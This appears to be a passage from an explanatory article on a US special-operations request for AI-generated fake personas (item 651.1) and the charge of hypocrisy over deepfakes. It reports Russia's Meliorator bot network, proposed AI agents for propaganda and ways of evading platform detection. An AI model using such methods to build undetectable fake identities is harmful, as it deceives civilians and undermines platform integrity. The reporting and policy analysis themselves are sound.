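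Collection comes under different rules. Section 2.9 of Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, covers "undisclosed participation," which means joining an organization in the United States on behalf of an intelligence agency without telling the organization's officials. Intelligence personnel may do this only under approved procedures, which for the Defense Department are in Procedure 10 of its Manual 5240.01. Entering an American group's members-only forum under a false name could count as joining, but reading a public page does not. A forum run by and for foreigners abroad would mostly fall outside the rule. Online groups with members in many countries are harder to classify.

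The order also treats the two uses of a persona differently. With approval, an intelligence officer may join an American organization to gather information without disclosing their intelligence affiliation. They may not join to influence the organization or its members, except as part of a lawful FBI investigation or when the group is made up mainly of foreigners and is reasonably believed to act for a foreign power. Using a fake persona in an American forum could therefore be lawful until the operator used it to influence the members.

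Platforms' own rules are terms of service, not law, and the usual penalty for breaking them is removal. Meta bans "coordinated inauthentic behavior," which it defines as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the center. It applies the ban to such efforts "no matter who's behind them." Twitter removed the 2022 network's accounts on its platform under a policy on "platform manipulation and spam." A lone persona that only gathers information would not meet Meta's definition because it doesn't try to manipulate public debate, but Facebook separately requires people to represent themselves authentically and removes fake accounts.

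The Intercept reported in December 2022 that SOCOM had persuaded Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts in violation of the company's policies. JSOC's request did not depend on such permission. Its specification included settings "undetectable by social media algorithms," so a company that met it would have been helping to evade platform rules, whatever the personas were for.

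## Was the United States seeking what it condemns in others?

In an October 2024 Intercept article, Biddle accused the United States of pursuing "the exact same technologies and techniques it condemns" when rival states use them, citing official warnings about deepfakes from the previous year or so. Whether the charge holds depends on whether officials objected to the technology itself, to hiding who is behind a message, to interfering in another country's politics, or to harming the public. A plan to gather information with invented people contradicts an objection to the technology, but not one to election interference.

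### What American officials condemned

*Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, which the NSA, FBI and CISA published in September 2023, supports the charge least of the warnings. The agencies wrote that synthetic media has "both positive and malicious purposes" and that they had seen limited evidence of state-sponsored actors using sophisticated deepfakes. They worried mainly about people who impersonate executives to steal money or break into networks. Biddle reported that the agencies described the spread of deepfakes as a "top risk" for 2023, but they took that description from a list by the consultancy Eurasia Group.

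One passage comes close to item 651.1. The agencies warned about "fake online accounts used in social engineering attempts," meaning accounts that trick people into giving up information or access. JSOC's personas would do much the same if they befriended strangers to get information from them. The agencies also pointed readers to a tool for detecting faces made with StyleGAN3, a later version of the only technology JSOC named.

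Two other warnings were about danger more than wrongdoing. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, asked for help detecting deepfakes. According to The Intercept, the unit called them "increasingly common and credible" and a significant threat to the department, especially in the hands of adversaries. At a briefing the same year, intelligence officials described AI-generated content as a "malign influence accelerant" for Russia, China and Iran. Neither statement rules out American use of such content, since a military can defend against a technique that it also uses.

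The State Department condemned foreign information manipulation in moral terms. When it announced its Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation in January 2024, it said authoritarian governments use such manipulation to "shred the fabric of free and democratic societies." Britain and Canada endorsed the framework the following month in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (2024), which describes foreign information manipulation as a threat to democratic values and human rights. The framework's five areas of action are defenses against foreign campaigns and do not limit a government's own campaigns. They cover national strategies, government institutions, technical capacity, civil society and the media, and work with other countries.

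James Rubin, who then led the State Department's Global Engagement Center, said in an interview that every government should be free to convey its views, "but they should have to admit who they are," and that covertly inserting information was wrong. His objection to concealment applies to the United States as much as to Russia. An American persona that posted propaganda would break Rubin's rule, one that only read other people's posts would not, and one that chatted with strangers under a false name would fall somewhere in between.

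The United States had also made promises about its own conduct. In April 2022 it launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet with 60 partners, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022). TechRadar's *World leaders sign landmark 'future of the internet' pact* reported that the signatories promised not to undermine elections with online misinformation campaigns. In September 2023 the United States joined a declaration on information integrity. One of its commitments, as summarized in Global Affairs Canada's *Information integrity online*, is to "abstain from and condemn state-led disinformation campaigns."

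The commitment is much narrower. The full text, DFAT's *Global declaration on information integrity online*, commits governments to abstain only from campaigns that willfully spread inaccurate information "with the intent and effect" of undermining justice or democratic processes. Using a fake account to gather information does not break that commitment. Even the Pentagon's campaign against China's Covid vaccine, which ended before the declaration, might not have broken it, because the campaign attacked confidence in a vaccine rather than in a court or an election.

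Most of these officials condemned the use of deception by foreign or authoritarian states, rather than deception in general. This makes it harder to show that the United States contradicted its own words, but it does little to answer the underlying complaint that American officials exempt their own side from the standard.

### A Russian network of invented people

The closest foreign parallel became public on 9 July 2024, three months before Biddle's article. The Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian network of invented people, many of whom claimed to be Americans. The department said that a deputy editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT had led development of the network's software, and that an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, ran the organization behind the accounts with the Kremlin's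 approval and money.

The FBI and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force described the software, Meliorator, in a technical advisory with Dutch and Canadian agencies. Operators used a control panel to create false identities, which the makers called "souls," and assign them automated actions, or "thoughts," such as sharing a post. A second component controlled the accounts.

| Feature | Item 651.1 | Meliorator |
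|---|---|---|
| Stage | Request to industry, with no known product | In use on X |
| Purpose | Gathering information from public forums | Spreading messages that favored the Russian government |
| Quantity | Five or ten personas | 968 accounts identified |
| Output | Face images, selfie videos, backgrounds and sound | Profiles with biographical details, and automated activity |
| Avoiding detection | Images that withstand machine and platform scrutiny | Internet addresses that matched a persona's claimed location, and ways around login checks |

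Meliorator and JSOC's request both involve invented people who pass as real and evade a platform's defenses, so Biddle was right that the techniques overlap. They differ most in purpose and scale. Meliorator was built to post, while JSOC did not ask for posting. SOCOM's 2025 request for AI agents that post replies is much closer to Meliorator, and the charge of hypocrisy fits that request better than item 651.1.

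American officials accused Russia of using the network to spread disinformation and sow discord, but the Justice Department argued that the operators had broken sanctions and money-laundering laws when they paid for the American domains. It did not rely on a ban on fake personas. Prosecutors used similar laws in September 2024, according to Just Security. They charged two RT employees under the law on foreign agents and seized 32 domains from another Russian operation, Doppelganger, under money-laundering and trademark laws.

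### The charge and the replies

In October 2024, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Intercept that the technology requested in item 651.1 has "no legitimate use cases besides deception." Khlaaf predicted that American use would embolden other militaries and adversaries to do the same, and would make it harder to tell truth from fiction.

Khlaaf's remark about deception is too broad for face generators in general, but it is right about what JSOC specified. The only use for a face that can pass a platform's checks is to present it as a real person's. But deception can be legitimate. The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, and police use undercover officers. Khlaaf's argument therefore needs a reason why JSOC's deception would be worse. A plausible one is that most people on public forums are civilians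 who are not suspected of anything.

The prediction about emboldening others is harder to assess. RT had access to Meliorator as early as 2022, before The Intercept reported SOCOM's first deepfake request, so news of that request cannot have prompted the Russian project. But an American request can still weaken American objections, because any government that Washington accuses can now cite it. In March 2023, Max Rizzuto, a deepfakes researcher at DFRLab, responded to the first request by comparing the problem to nuclear nonproliferation. The comparison supports Khlaaf's view that restraint by one state matters to the others, although face generators are far easier to copy than nuclear weapons.

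Daniel Byman, a Georgetown University professor who sat on a State Department advisory board, also responded to item 651.1 in October 2024. He saw a tension between the parts of the government that need the public to believe them and the parts whose job is deception. The Pentagon contains both, and its public affairs office counters disinformation by publishing factual information, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Byman said there was "a legitimate concern that the U.S. will be seen as hypocritical" and worried that Americans would become more suspicious of what their government tells them.

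A government can have good reasons to employ both spokespeople and spies and still lose credibility when someone exposes the spies' methods. Offices that had no say in the deception, such as those that issue health warnings, would also lose credibility.

The most detailed reply to the charge came earlier and concerned the 2022 request. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, written in June 2023 or later, Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who had advised JSOC, took up Biddle's suggestion of hypocrisy. He thought it "not entirely scandalous" that SOCOM was exploring deepfakes, since the military researches many things. He argued that in war, deepfakes could confuse an enemy and protect troops on the move, but that in peacetime competition the damage to American credibility outweighed any benefit.

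Item 651.1 does badly by that test. JSOC did not limit its personas to armed conflict, and intelligence services routinely gather information from public forums. Tramazzo also sorted deepfakes into five categories and suggested military uses for the four that show real people, living or dead, with or without consent. For the fifth, invented people and events, Tramazzo gave only foreign examples. One was Vladimir Bondarenko, a Ukrainian blogger invented by Russian hackers. Another was a supposed Russian soldier with 400,000 followers on the Chinese version of TikTok, who was a deepfake controlled by a Chinese user. Tramazzo also noted that Congress included recordings of "individuals who do not exist" when it ordered a study of foreign deepfakes in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which means American lawmakers treated invented people as a possible foreign weapon years before JSOC asked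 for some.

The other defenses date from 2025 and concern influence campaigns. Commenting on SOCOM's request for AI agents that August, William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that China and Russia were already running AI-enabled influence efforts at scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses." Khlaaf objected in the same article that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin," so a tool acquired as a countermeasure would let the military do what its adversaries do. Even if Marcellino is right, his argument does little to justify item 651.1, because five or ten personas are not a response at scale and reading forums does not directly counter propaganda.

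Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology on the National Security Council, said in that article that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers were wrongly convinced about the day and direction of an American raid. His remark covered only soldiers. The Intercept contrasted it with the military's record of manipulating civilians, citing the vaccine campaign. JSOC could not easily separate soldiers from civilians on a public forum, where most of the people its personas met would be civilians.

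Yayboke made the fullest case for going on the offensive in *Channeling Augustus*, a 2025 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Yayboke, who is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, did not mention SOCOM or respond to any of Biddle's reports. The commentary proposes that AI agents find the important online sources in a foreign country, track what they publish, and advise on when and to whom to send a message. Yayboke would forbid domestic use, require human control at several points, and protect civilians, but sees no need to "play fair" with foreign adversaries who show no such restraint. This openly accepts a kind of double standard, on the ground that rivals' conduct determines what is acceptable. The proposal also shows that much information can be collected without fake people, because the agents work from published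 material.

### A review process for government deepfakes

Some critics wanted rules for government deepfakes rather than a ban. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told The Intercept in March 2023 that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire" on disinformation. He added that if the military and intelligence agencies did use deepfakes for targeted operations, that use had to be "subject to review and oversight."

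Meserole had already helped to propose such a review. Two months before that first report, *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) called for a "Deepfakes Equities Process." That May, *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* explained its model, the process American agencies use for software flaws. When an agency discovers an unknown flaw, it can exploit the flaw against an enemy or protect everyone by telling the manufacturer. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. Their representatives try to agree on what to do and vote if they can't, and an agency in the minority can appeal to the National Security Council. Deepfakes pose a similar choice between helping one operation and protecting everyone who relies on the same information.

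Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian developed the idea in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, which CSIS published in March 2024, seven months before the news of item 651.1. They put five scenarios to six experts, among them retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a former White House lawyer. From the answers they drew seven questions for officials to ask before using a deepfake:

- Will it work, and would something honest work as well?
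- Who will see it?
- Could it harm innocent people?
- Is it legal under international law?
- Whom does it depict or target?
- Is the goal serious enough, such as stopping an immediate threat?
- Can anyone trace it back to the government?

A "deepfake equities commission" would weigh the answers. A senior director of the National Security Council would chair it, and its members would come from the State, Treasury, Justice and Defense Departments and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Because those agencies tend to overlook effects at home, the commission might also include someone from civil society with a security clearance. It would presume against using deepfakes, and the president would have to approve any exception. In wartime the president could delegate the decision to the secretary of defense, and officials might later approve some routine categories in advance.

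The proposal does not fit item 651.1 well. None of the five scenarios involves an invented person. Four involve fake videos of real people, such as a dictator, and the fifth involves false design documents that a company leaves for thieves. The question about whom a deepfake depicts assumes a real person who could suffer from it or deny it, and an invented person can do neither. A persona that talks to a few people would do well on audience size, since the experts feared wide circulation most. It might do badly on traceability, because a single persona used for months gives investigators more to find than a single video does. Byman and colleagues note that international lawyers generally do not regard online espionage as a violation of sovereignty, so legal concerns would probably not stop JSOC.

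Presidential approval for every fake profile would be impractical, and an intelligence office would press for an approved category instead. Review could then become a formality for the kind of persona JSOC described. Most of what outsiders know about the software process comes from one document released in 2017, and an equally secretive deepfake commission could restrain officials without reassuring the public. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, a shorter version from May 2024 by the same three authors, cited SOCOM's reported interest in deepfakes as a sign that the question was no longer hypothetical. The government has not announced a deepfake commission.

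### Official reaction and the change in policy

Item 651.1 drew little official response. Biddle's October 2024 article includes no comment from SOCOM, which had not answered The Intercept's request for comment in March 2023 either. No statement about the item from Congress or a social media company is known.

SOCOM did reply in August 2025, when The Intercept reported its interest in AI agents for propaganda. Its spokesperson, Dan Lessard, said that the Defense Department's rules for responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making. He added that SOCOM's online influence work complied with American law and policy and did "not target the American public." His statement addresses the complaint about legality but not the one about double standards. A Russian spokesperson could just as fairly say that Meliorator complied with Russian law and did not target the Russian public. Lessard's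 statement also concerned influence operations, so it leaves SOCOM's view of personas for gathering intelligence unclear.

By then the government had stopped much of the work that had made it look inconsistent. The Independent reported that Republicans in Congress had blocked extending the Global Engagement Center's mandate, and a smaller State Department office continued its work. ASIS International (2025) described how that office closed: President Trump ordered a review of it in January 2025, the department fired about 80 of its contractors in March, and on 16 April it put the remaining staff of about 40 on paid leave. The department also removed the 2024 framework from its website. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused the office of censoring Americans. As a senator in 2018, he had called deepfakes "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies."

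In September 2025 the department ended its agreements with European countries on countering disinformation from Russia, China and Iran. Rubin, who had left in December 2024, called this a "unilateral act of disarmament" and estimated that about 22 countries in Europe and Africa had signed such agreements, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US ends cooperation with Europe on countering disinformation* (2025). EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, noted that the dismantling came despite documented foreign attempts to interfere in the 2024 election.

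After these closures, Washington did less to oppose foreign deception, while SOCOM kept looking for better means of its own. This narrowed the gap between American words and conduct and so weakened the charge of hypocrisy. For anyone who shared Khlaaf's concern, though, it was the wrong way to narrow the gap, because a government that no longer condemns a practice has less reason to refrain from it.

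SOCOM's own commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned in August 2026 that AI deception threatens future operations and raises the chances of a large conflict, as Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A Ukrainian summary of the article, InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), lists fake identities, synthetic voices and cloned faces among the fakes that can now fool even professionals. Pranksters had already used AI on Bradley's headquarters. Bradley led JSOC in 2024, when it issued item 651.1, though there is no evidence that he knew of the entry.

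Bradley was describing a military danger rather than accusing anyone of a wrong, so the warning does not contradict JSOC's request. But it does point to a practical problem with the request. If other states fill online forums with invented people, American operators who use personas to gather information there may end up befriending another state's personas.
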